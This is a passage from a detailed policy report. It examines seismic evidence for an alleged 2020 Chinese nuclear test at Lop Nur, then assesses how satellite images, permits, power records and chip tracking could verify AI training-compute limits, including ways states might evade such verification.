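NORSAR, the Norwegian centre that told the Pentagon in 1997 that the Kara Sea event was offshore, found the 09:18 signal independently. Liang quotes its statement of 19 February 2026, which describes "strong compressional waves compared to shear waves". Explosions usually produce this pattern, known as a high P/S ratio. But NORSAR added that earthquakes can produce it too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could not determine the location precisely. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

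One reason to be cautious about a high P/S ratio from a single station is that an earthquake's S waves are strong in some directions and weak in others. A station in a weak direction can measure a high ratio for an ordinary earthquake. With ten stations around the source, an analyst would notice that the ratio was high at some and low at others, but can't see this variation with only one station, however good it is.

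Kim, Fisk and Bottone found that the P/S ratios of Chinese tests recorded in Kazakhstan, where Makanchi is located, hardly changed with the size of the test. Old Chinese tests are therefore a fairer comparison for a small event recorded at Makanchi than the large Soviet tests were in the Kara Sea case. But the Chinese tests were still far larger than magnitude 2.75, so any comparison means extrapolating to a much smaller event.

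A later earthquake in the same area was much easier to identify. On 27 February 2022, stations recorded a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site. If it had been a normal explosion, the Semipalatinsk formula would have given a yield of about 3 kilotons. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared recordings from central Asia with those of past events and found that the event resembled the region's earthquakes more than China's old tests. The signals were clearest in central Asia and Alaska and weaker in China, Europe and Australia. Gibbons and colleagues attribute this to the earthquake radiating its waves unevenly.

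Their paper came out within about three months, and the 2022 earthquake did not become an international dispute. Its waves were roughly 110 times as strong as those of a magnitude 2.75 event, which gave many stations usable records. The earthquake also gives analysts a known earthquake near the test site, and they can compare its P/S ratio at a Kazakh station with the ratio from 2020.

On the published evidence, an explosion is a reasonable reading of the 2020 signal, and perhaps the more likely one. But Yeaw's claim that it was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake" goes too far. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, had the same ratio and told Brumfiel that the event could still have been natural.

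### How large an explosion?

Converting magnitude 2.75 into a yield requires assumptions about the rock and the slope of the magnitude-yield formula. The table gives the yield for three sets of constants from earlier in this report, along with two published estimates. The right-hand columns show each yield multiplied by possible decoupling factors.

| Source of the estimate | Ordinary explosion | Decoupled by 10 | Decoupled by 20 | Decoupled by 40 |
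|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk constant 4.45, slope 0.75 | 5 tons | 54 tons | 110 tons | 220 tons |
| NORSAR, as given by Osugi | 3–15 tons | 30–150 tons | 60–300 tons | 120–600 tons |
| State Department, as given by SWP | 10 tons | 100 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons |
| Semipalatinsk constant 4.45, slope 1 | 20 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons |
| Nevada constant 4.05, slope 1 | 50 tons | 500 tons | 1,000 tons | 2,000 tons |

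Dando told Brumfiel that magnitude 2.75 might correspond to tens of tons, or to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton in a large cavity. This is higher than the 3 to 15 tons in Osugi's account of NORSAR's analysis, but both estimates are defensible because the choice of slope alone changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost four. The formula gives the State Department's figure of 10 tons with a slope of 0.75 and a constant of 4.25, the value seismologists have used for North Korea, although the match may be a coincidence.

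The magnitude is also uncertain. The first estimate for the Kara Sea event was about half a unit too high, and a similar correction here would reduce every yield in the table to a third or less of its listed value.

Decoupling adds the most uncertainty. Liang notes that China's earlier underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other kinds of rock, so the factor of 70 measured in salt does not apply. Estimates for hard rock range from 5 to 40, with the lowest for tunnel-shaped cavities.

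A large decoupling factor also requires a large cavity. If fully decoupling a kiloton takes a cavity 25 metres in radius at a depth of about a kilometre, 400 tons takes a radius of about 18 metres, and the tester would have to remove about 26,000 cubic metres of rock without anyone noticing. Gas can also leak through cracks in hard rock. Kitov considers salt the best place to contain the debris completely and suggests that areas with thick salt deposits are worth searching.

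The yield affects what China could have learned from a test. The National Research Council's 2012 review, as Liang summarizes it, found that explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield designs, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced weapons. The plausible yields for June 2020 range from below 100 tons to above it, so the seismic signal alone isn't enough to tell what kind of test it was, if it was a test at all.

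### The argument from a collapsing cavity

In August 2026, SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, published *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, which draws firmer conclusions than NORSAR's earlier analysis. It places the event beneath the test site and says the signal matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining explosions, but it offers no new seismic measurements for either claim. The CTBTO's estimated locations for the event are well away from the site, and NORSAR had specifically left open the possibility of a natural earthquake.

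Yeaw had described a single explosion, so the American account leaves one of the two signals unexplained. SWP suggests that a nuclear device went off in a cavity, which then collapsed and produced the second signal 12 seconds later. Collapses do follow nuclear tests, as one did eight and a half minutes after North Korea's 2017 test. But two signals this close together can also come from a pair of ordinary small earthquakes, where one slip on a fault sets off another.

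The CTBTO's positions for the two events are 59 km apart, but the margin of error is large enough that the second event could have been a collapse. A collapse fits badly with strong decoupling, which requires the cavity's walls to deform very little. If the roof fell in 12 seconds after the explosion, the explosion had probably damaged the walls badly, and the decoupling factor may have been well below 20. SWP uses a factor of "at least 20 to 40", although 40 is the highest anyone has measured in hard rock.

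Someone with the Makanchi recordings could test the idea. A collapse should have a low P/S ratio and little high-frequency energy, so the two signals ought to look quite different. If they look alike, two earthquakes or two explosions would be a better explanation.

SWP also argues that the yield points to a nuclear device. It multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, and considers the resulting 200 to 400 tons too large for the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. This argument is circular, because the main reason to assume decoupling is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption the yield is about 10 tons, which chemical explosives can easily produce.

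SWP acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. Part of its case is political. It argues that China has few past tests to draw on, has good reasons to want more data, and has offered no convincing alternative explanation. China's motive makes a test more plausible in general, but no more likely on 22 June than on any other day in 2020.

### Searching the treaty data again

Ivan Kitov, who co-wrote the chapter on the treaty's data centre cited earlier in this report, reprocessed the treaty's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020. He knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, and he searched all three days in case the news reports had used a different time zone. He searched an area from 38° to 45° north and 84° to 93° east, with Lop Nur near the middle.

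Kitov used cross-correlation, with 76 past events from the reviewed bulletin as templates. For each point on a 1.5-degree grid, he chose the nearby event recorded by the most and best stations, then repeated the process to get a second set. A program compared these templates with the new recordings and looked for matches at several stations with arrival times that fitted a single source.

The search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with a history of seismic activity, including clusters near the northwestern and southeastern corners of the area. Twenty occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov took this as a sign that many were blasts at open-pit mines or other industrial activity. No analyst had reviewed the candidates.

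The alleged test at 09:18 falls in those busy hours, but the paper does not list the times of the individual events, so readers can't check whether any of the 12 was at 09:18. Even a full list without an event at that time would prove little, because Kitov's method requires signals from enough stations to support an event, and by Osugi's account NORSAR found this one at a single station. Kitov's templates also came from bulletins since 2003, so none was a recording of an announced Chinese nuclear test, the last of which was in 1996. Such a recording would be the natural template for finding another Chinese test.

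The templates were also far apart. Even if each could find events up to 10 km away, a generous assumption for stations at regional distances, all 76 would cover about 4 percent of the area Kitov searched. In a 2020 report cited by Liang, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Livermore wrote that templates from known test sites might let the treaty system find new explosions of a few tons or less. Repeating Kitov's search using recordings of the 1990s tests as templates would be much more informative.

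His results do show how common small events are in this region. If ten events a day were spread evenly across it, one would occur within 100 km of the test site about every two days. The actual rate near the site is probably lower, because many of the events were at known mining or earthquake locations.

How strongly the signal supports the allegation therefore depends largely on how the US government identified 22 June as the date. If satellite images or intercepted conversations had already pointed to that afternoon, a signal from the right direction at the right time would be strong support. But if the government started with the signal, or found it by searching months of recordings for something that looked like an explosion, its timing is not further evidence of a test. The government has not said which of these it did.

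### What the open stations could add

People began searching public data as soon as DiNanno named the date. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reported on 11 February that Jeffrey Lewis had found no sign of an explosion near the test site. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the satellite images inconclusive. It also found no event at the site in several public databases. The only event it found on 22 June 2020 was one of magnitude 4.1, about 200 km away.

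We can't learn much from either search. A database lists only events that someone has already detected and located, and Lewis searched before Yeaw announced the time. An analyst searching a whole day of records will ignore many faint wiggles that would deserve attention at exactly 09:18.

That larger event was the one at 10:38, which EMSC puts 24 km from Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, at magnitude 4.2. EMSC's list of arrival times includes both the treaty array at Makanchi and MAKZ, an open station of the Global Seismographic Network about 20 km from the array. The P wave reached the array at 10:39:16.8 and MAKZ 2.6 seconds later. So MAKZ was working 80 minutes after the alleged test, and the archive very probably has its recording from 09:18 too.

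Anyone could request that recording. A P wave from Lop Nur takes a little under two minutes to reach Makanchi, and the S wave follows more than a minute later. A window from 09:17 to 09:25 would include both events, whether 09:18 was when the explosion happened or when its first wave reached the station. At 40 samples a second in three directions, those eight minutes come to about 230 kilobytes before compression. The US Geological Survey runs MAKZ under the network code IU, so Amazon's free copy of the archive should include it as well.

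The analyst could use the 10:38 event to judge whether the earlier signal should be visible at MAKZ. The treaty's data centre gave the 10:38 event a magnitude of 3.87, and EMSC gave it 4.2. A magnitude 2.75 event would produce a signal 13 to 28 times weaker, and the extra distance of at least 200 km would weaken it further. If the 10:38 signal was only 20 times stronger than the noise at MAKZ, the earlier one would be lost in the noise.

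There is a fair chance that noise would hide the signal at MAKZ, which is a single station, whereas the treaty array combines many sensors to suppress noise. A blank record at MAKZ would therefore not show that the array's signal was false. A visible signal would be more useful, because outsiders could measure its P/S ratio themselves and compare it with the ratios of the 2022 earthquake and other known events at the same station. It would not be a fully independent observation, though, because the waves reaching MAKZ left the source in nearly the same direction as those reaching the array. If an earthquake's S waves were weak at one, they would be weak at the other.

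The network's station at Ürümqi could help more. It is about 260 km from the test site, a third as far as Makanchi, so its signal should be much stronger. It could also help locate the event, whose position is disputed. Assuming the gap between the P and S waves grows by 0.11 seconds per kilometre, it would be about 29 seconds for an event at the test site and 38 to 41 seconds for one at the CTBTO's positions, a difference a seismologist could see by eye.

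Ürümqi's waveforms are in EarthScope's main archive if the station was recording at the time. Because Ürümqi is in China, an analyst who found a gap at 09:18 would have to consider whether someone had interfered with the station, as happened at Nilore before Pakistan's tests. The analyst would then need to know how often the station had dropped out in the preceding months.

Even with both stations, the location would remain poorly constrained in one direction. Makanchi and Ürümqi are both northwest of Lop Nur, and their bearings from it differ by less than 25 degrees, so their distance circles cross at a shallow angle. Other Kazakh stations could improve the location. PDGK, which also recorded the 10:38 event, is much farther west. Kazakhstan's national data centre contributed readings of that event to EMSC and may have useful recordings from 09:18.

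### What would settle it

China has the best recordings. Paul Richards, the Columbia University seismologist who worked on the Kara Sea and North Korean cases, points to the China Earthquake Administration's large network, which outsiders mostly cannot use. "Seismologists in China surely have such data sets," he says in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, a news article in *Science* by Stone (2026). He suggests encouraging China to direct other scientists to the relevant data sets.

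Outsiders would need to check data from an accused government. They could ask for each station's recordings from the whole day, including the 10:38 event, and compare them with those from open stations. It would be difficult to alter the 09:18 signal at a dozen stations so that the arrival times, wave shapes and strengths still agreed with one another and with MAKZ. If the event was an earthquake or a mine blast, China could easily embarrass the United States by publishing these recordings. It has not done so, which counts slightly against it, although governments often keep such data closed out of habit.

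According to Newsday, Yeaw said that China had refused during talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

Kazakhstan could publish the Makanchi array's recordings without China's agreement, because host states may release what their own treaty stations record. With a few minutes of that data, any seismologist could measure the ratio, compare the two signals and see how large the errors in direction are. The data would probably not prove what happened, but the debate could at least be based on the signal itself rather than on officials' descriptions of it.

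Better seismology would not show whether the event was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst formerly at the University of New South Wales, told Stone that the shaking could have come from a chemical explosion of a few tons. He saw nothing in the published information to prove that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear, or that it happened at the test site. Radioactive debris would be the best proof, but neither government nor the CTBTO has announced finding any. The US Air Force has aircraft that sample the air for such debris. If one collected any in 2020, the United States could settle the matter by releasing the measurements, although that might reveal how it collects intelligence. New air samples would not help, because the short-lived xenon from a 2020 explosion would have decayed long ago.

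On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosives were in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear explosion. Recordings of the experiment could narrow the range of decoupling factors in the table above. Outsiders will benefit if the agency puts the recordings in the open archive, as it did with those of a 2019 explosion in Nevada.

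The treaty would provide other methods if it were in force. Osugi suggests that China could give advance notice of chemical explosions above 300 tons, which might prevent suspicions like this one. Notice would help with a mine blast, which would need about 600 to 2,000 tons of explosive to produce magnitude 2.75 because firing in stages weakens the signal by 1.5 to 2 magnitude units. But a single chemical charge of 10 or 20 tons could produce the same magnitude and would be far below the 300-ton threshold.

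Governments could also request an on-site inspection. Stone describes instruments for finding hidden cavities, which measure small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance, or send vibrations through the ground. Unlike xenon, a cavity or a zone of collapsed rock would still be there years later. Inspectors could also drill for long-lived radioactive debris.

Inspectors would first have to decide where to look. The treaty allows them to search 1,000 square kilometres, and the CTBTO's two positions are too far apart to fit in one circle of that area. A circle that contained either position would not include the test site. Without better seismic data, inspectors could spend weeks in the wrong part of the desert and find nothing, and China could present that as proof of its innocence.

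## Finding and sizing AI data centres from images and public records

A public record of AI computing would need the properties that make open seismic recordings useful for checking claims about nuclear tests. Instruments outside the operator's control would have to record a physical signal that the operator cannot fully suppress, and anyone should be able to get the raw data. Analysts would also need known cases, like seismologists' reference events, to measure their errors and find out what they miss.

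Most claims worth checking are about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, a government might promise that nobody in its territory will exceed 10^26 operations in one training run. Large runs take place in data centres full of specialized chips, so outsiders start by looking for the buildings.

### What verification proposals expect from outside observation

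Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest monitoring system for each type of nuclear treaty, including the test-ban network, had no known major failures. An earlier inspection system that concentrated on declared nuclear sites had repeatedly missed secret ones. For AI, Baker proposed building checking mechanisms into the chips and sending inspectors to confirm that nobody had tampered with them. The paper did not suggest an equivalent of the seismic network.

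Later work gives outside observation a larger role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It also lists ways to defeat each one. A government could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal an extreme case, a cluster of chips under the sea.

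Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Six include satellites, seven include on-site inspectors, and only one includes geophysical sensing, which includes seismology. They concluded that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. If an agreement had to cover ever smaller amounts of computing, the search for hidden sites would be the first part to fail.

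The proposal that includes geophysical sensing, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because very few companies can make the chips and several small data centres can work together on one training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite images and open sources such as news reports mainly to choose sites for inspection. No such agreement exists yet, so there are no inspectors to send, and outsiders have to rely on remote sensing and open sources alone, which these researchers expected to need support from other methods.

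### Counting cooling fans

The table lists the main public records. Most of the information comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization finds and sizes large AI data centres, and from the Federation of American Scientists' report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

| Record | Who publishes it, and for where | How often | Price | Main source of error |
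|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images at 10 metres a pixel | European Space Agency, worldwide | About every five days | Free | Too coarse to show cooling equipment |
| Satellite images at 50 cm or better | Airbus, Vantor and other companies, worldwide | When a customer orders one, or from an archive | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre | Power estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of two |
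| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments, mostly in the United States | When someone builds or expands a site | Usually free | Plans change |
| Requests for grid power | Some American utilities and grid operators | Irregularly | Free | A request is not yet consumption |
| Company reports | Listed companies, and others if they choose | Quarterly or yearly | Free | Announcements can run ahead of construction |
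| Trade statistics | Customs agencies in most countries | Usually monthly | Mostly free | Broad categories mix AI chips with other products |

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Modern AI chips run so hot that most sites need large cooling units outdoors or on the roof, and the fans on top are countable from above. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the cooling units:

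IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. Epoch normally uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from those measurements. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

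Agreement is usually less exact. In other cases where Epoch AI had a figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned it using the same comparisons. Epoch also found that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide to the model's accuracy. Yield estimates for nuclear tests are often less precise than that.

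The method depends on recognizing the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Images are also better at showing construction than use. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. FAS found that large parts of the foundations were still missing in an image from 3 April, and that the steel was only nearing completion in late August. FAS says Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company originally promised to start operations by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion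 of the first phase to December 2026.

Photographs helped enforce a limit on gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints it began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The photographs were useful because turbines are easy to count and local residents could compare the number with a written limit. Photographs could not have shown how many operations the chips inside had carried out.

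Heat should be a better sign of use than a row of fans, which may be idle. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Epoch currently uses thermal images only occasionally, taken from drones, to find out when a site has started operating. Drones have to fly close to the site, so a government could keep them away. Landsat's free satellite images show heat worldwide, but at roughly 100 metres a pixel they are too coarse to examine individual cooling units.

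### Permits and power requests in the United States

American data centres appear in many official records. Their diesel backup generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit that gives the number and size of the generators. Permit applications often include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. Many local governments put these documents online, though some publish more than others.

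Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but it has become less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly install backup generators that can supply much less power than the site uses. A permit also describes a plan that the developer may never finish. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Utilities provide another check. Memphis's public utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, and that it was building a second substation to supply it. A satellite image from that October shows that the new substation is about the same size as an earlier one with a planned capacity of 150 MW, so an analyst comparing the two would get roughly the right total. Epoch's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW. MISO, which runs the grid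 in a large part of the central United States, has also reported large new power loads, many of them data centres.

Company documents sometimes give more detail than any of these sources. Crusoe, which built the Stargate data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. From that report and other records, Epoch had six estimates of the power used by each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Listed companies must report their total spending, but they don't have to disclose what each building contains.

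An American developer would find it hard to falsify all the records consistently because they come from different bodies. But the developer supplies much of the information, and a local government can stop publishing it. Only the images are independent in the way a foreign seismic station's recordings are.

When it launched its database, Epoch AI (2025) announced that it was releasing everything free, including the satellite images it had commissioned. Anyone can therefore recheck much of the work, for example by recounting the fans. Epoch estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. Many data centres below 100 MW are missing, and together they may hold a large amount of capacity.

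### China: one campus and a disputed total

Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm. The firm counted more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. SemiAnalysis sells its building-by-building data, so people without a subscription can't check the count.

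American-style company filings are of limited use in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity and rents nearly all of it, but it is privately held and files no annual report in the United States. The official figures cited in *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), 633 large data centres in 2023 and a national target of 3×10^20 operations a second for 2025, don't show where the AI chips are.

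*Design Studio*, a study of the data-centre cluster at Zhangjiakou near Beijing, reports that global mapping services sometimes blurred the areas around the facilities or misplaced the streets, and that some Chinese databases were closed to users abroad. Chinese developers can also finish a 100 MW data centre in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so someone who buys one image a year could miss the whole construction. FAS gives 18 to 30 months as typical for most data centres.

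Even so, outsiders can learn a lot about a particular campus. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded it probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other zones could support 286 MW of IT power.

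They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. For the fourth, a local government had announced a completion filing in September 2026, so Chinese officials publish some useful records.

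Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the same four buildings at only 216 MW once the last one opens. This figure is lower because Epoch multiplies the capacity it sees by 76 percent, the share of server racks in use in the area according to a local report, which satellite images cannot verify. The site's published timeline has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026.

Converting megawatts to computing capacity adds much more uncertainty. Engineers often express a site's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Cottier and Bye estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate would be about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, which is strong evidence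 that Horinger is far behind.

### Following the chips

Nobody can see the chips at Horinger from above, so Cottier and Bye inferred their type from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. They checked the estimate against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by March 2026, so Horinger would hold around 11 percent of them, which is plausible.

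This check would detect an impossible number of chips, but it would not detect a different kind of chip. Per megawatt, Nvidia's newer B200 chips do almost three times as much computing as Huawei's 910C. If Huawei or a tenant had filled a hall with smuggled Nvidia chips, the cooling equipment could look the same, and the estimate of the hall's computing power would be far too low.

Customs data could in principle reveal such imports. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge of chips into a country that exceeds what its declared data centres need. Governments can do this much better than the public because they hold the individual shipment records. Published trade statistics usually group AI chips with other processors or computer parts. They also exclude chips that a country makes for itself.

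Government purchasing records sometimes link American hardware to a named user, which customs totals cannot do. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found American processors and graphics cards in a 2024 contract for a surveillance system at a vocational school in Xinjiang. But those chips were not powerful enough to fall under American export controls, and private companies like ByteDance do not publish such contracts.

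The location of a chip may not reveal who uses it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to be leasing almost 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026. They also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. Photographs of every data centre in China would show none of this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without a measure such as a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

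### How long would a large training run take?

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a site could carry out a 10^26-operation training run in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site would have to perform 1.3×10^19 operations a second. An H100 can do about 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly a fifth of its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so the run would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw 48 MW.

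The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips change the result. The table assumes that every chip achieves the same fraction of its peak. The B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 and needs about 2.5 kilowatts, based on its rated 1.2 kilowatts and Epoch's allowances for servers and cooling. The 910C does 0.76 times the work of an H100 and needs 2.1 kilowatts. This estimate is based on Horinger, where 170 MW of IT power for 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts a chip, which a PUE of 1.4 raises to 2.1.

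| Chip | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days | Power needed | Time for the same run at a 300 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 32,000 | 48 MW | 14 days |
| Nvidia B200 | 13,000 | 32 MW | 10 days |
| Huawei 910C | 42,000 | 89 MW | 27 days |

By the same arithmetic, Horinger could finish the run in about five weeks, or three to twelve weeks given the uncertainty about its chips. Colossus 2 would need less than three days. The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so these times are falling quickly.

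An observer who sees a 300 MW site can therefore say that its owner could complete a training run of more than 10^26 operations within a couple of weeks, but not that the owner has done so. The same chips could have been used to answer chatbot users' questions during those weeks, and the building would look the same. Electricity use fluctuates in distinctive ways during training, but images and permits don't record that. The Horinger timeline also has a gap of almost nine months, which would have been long enough for a run of that size even though only one building was operating then.

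Analysts of AI data centres are in a much weaker position than seismologists. A country can have a test site for decades without testing, but seismologists can tell when it does test because each test sends out its own waves. Public records reveal AI data centres, which are the equivalent of test sites, but not the individual computations run in them.

### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders can rarely compare their estimates of training compute with a developer's account. On 4 December 2026 they could, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high.

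The statement does not show how far off the estimates were. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, had put one model at 1.3×10^27 operations and identified it as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 was among the models below 10^26, that estimate was at least 13 times too high. But the statement covered only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest Claude models might be exceptions. Without a figure for each model, nobody can use the statement to calibrate a method. Seismologists would have the same problem if a government announced that most of its past nuclear tests were below a kiloton without saying which.

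Anthropic's claim that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations is probably true, although nobody outside the company has published a check of it and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that disclosure had a competitive downside. The company also wants regulators to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, and McCandlish expected the change to cover more of Anthropic's own models, perhaps adding more of them than it would for most rivals. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports both remarks.

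One likely reason for the high estimates is that outsiders have to guess how much of a developer's capacity went into a single model. A 300 MW site full of H100s could do about 6×10^26 operations in 90 days, so a training run of under 10^26 operations would use less than a sixth of that capacity. The rest could go to experiments, other models or customers. The uncertainty is even larger across the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use under half of the world's AI computing capacity.

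Only the developers can fill this gap at present. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed publishing three measurements, one of which was the allocation of the company's computing. Anthropic also planned to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor such figures, which would be a form of inspection that depends on the company's consent. An outsider with only public records can estimate a site's power to within 40 percent and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a model's training compute.

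### Smaller runs and split runs

A compute threshold is useful only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. McCandlish said that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms rather than more compute, and that AI systems doing research could speed this up. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data and teach models to reason, and existing rules often don't count it.

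If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the 48 MW in the H100 example would fall below 10 MW, the size at which satellites may start to miss sites, in a little over two years. A 90-day training run at Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is already below that size. It would need only about 3,200 H100s drawing 5 MW, or 1,300 B200s drawing 3 MW. A lower threshold makes sense for a regulator who can demand a company's records, but nobody could enforce it with satellite images.

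A cheater can also make up for a small site by running it for longer. A 10 MW site with B200 chips could complete even a 10^26 FLOP run in under ten months. Seismologists don't have this problem, because a tester cannot replace one large explosion with a long series of tiny ones.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could also split a large training run across sites with around 5,000 chips each. Seven sites with 4,600 H100s each would draw about 7 MW apiece, so each could escape notice. Sending data between them would slow training somewhat. The developer could also use part of the capacity of several known data centres instead of secret sites.

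backslashN's post concludes from Anthropic's figures that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they aren't already. That is a fair worry about a government trying to cheat, but less of one about companies competing openly, which have no reason to scatter their chips and will probably keep doing their largest runs at a few big sites that anyone can photograph.

Tracking chips looks more promising than looking for buildings as a way to catch a determined cheater, but public chip records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If those chips are about as powerful as an H100, one percent of them would be enough for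 a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

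## Electricity measurements as a possible signal of AI training

A data centre's electricity use changes from second to second with what its chips are doing, so it is the closest thing in AI to a seismic signal. Photographs and permits show only how much computing a site could do. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have published measurements from inside a data centre that clearly show the rhythm of a large training job. No published study appears to have used real recordings from outside a site to tell training from other kinds of computing.

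### Why power demand rises and falls together

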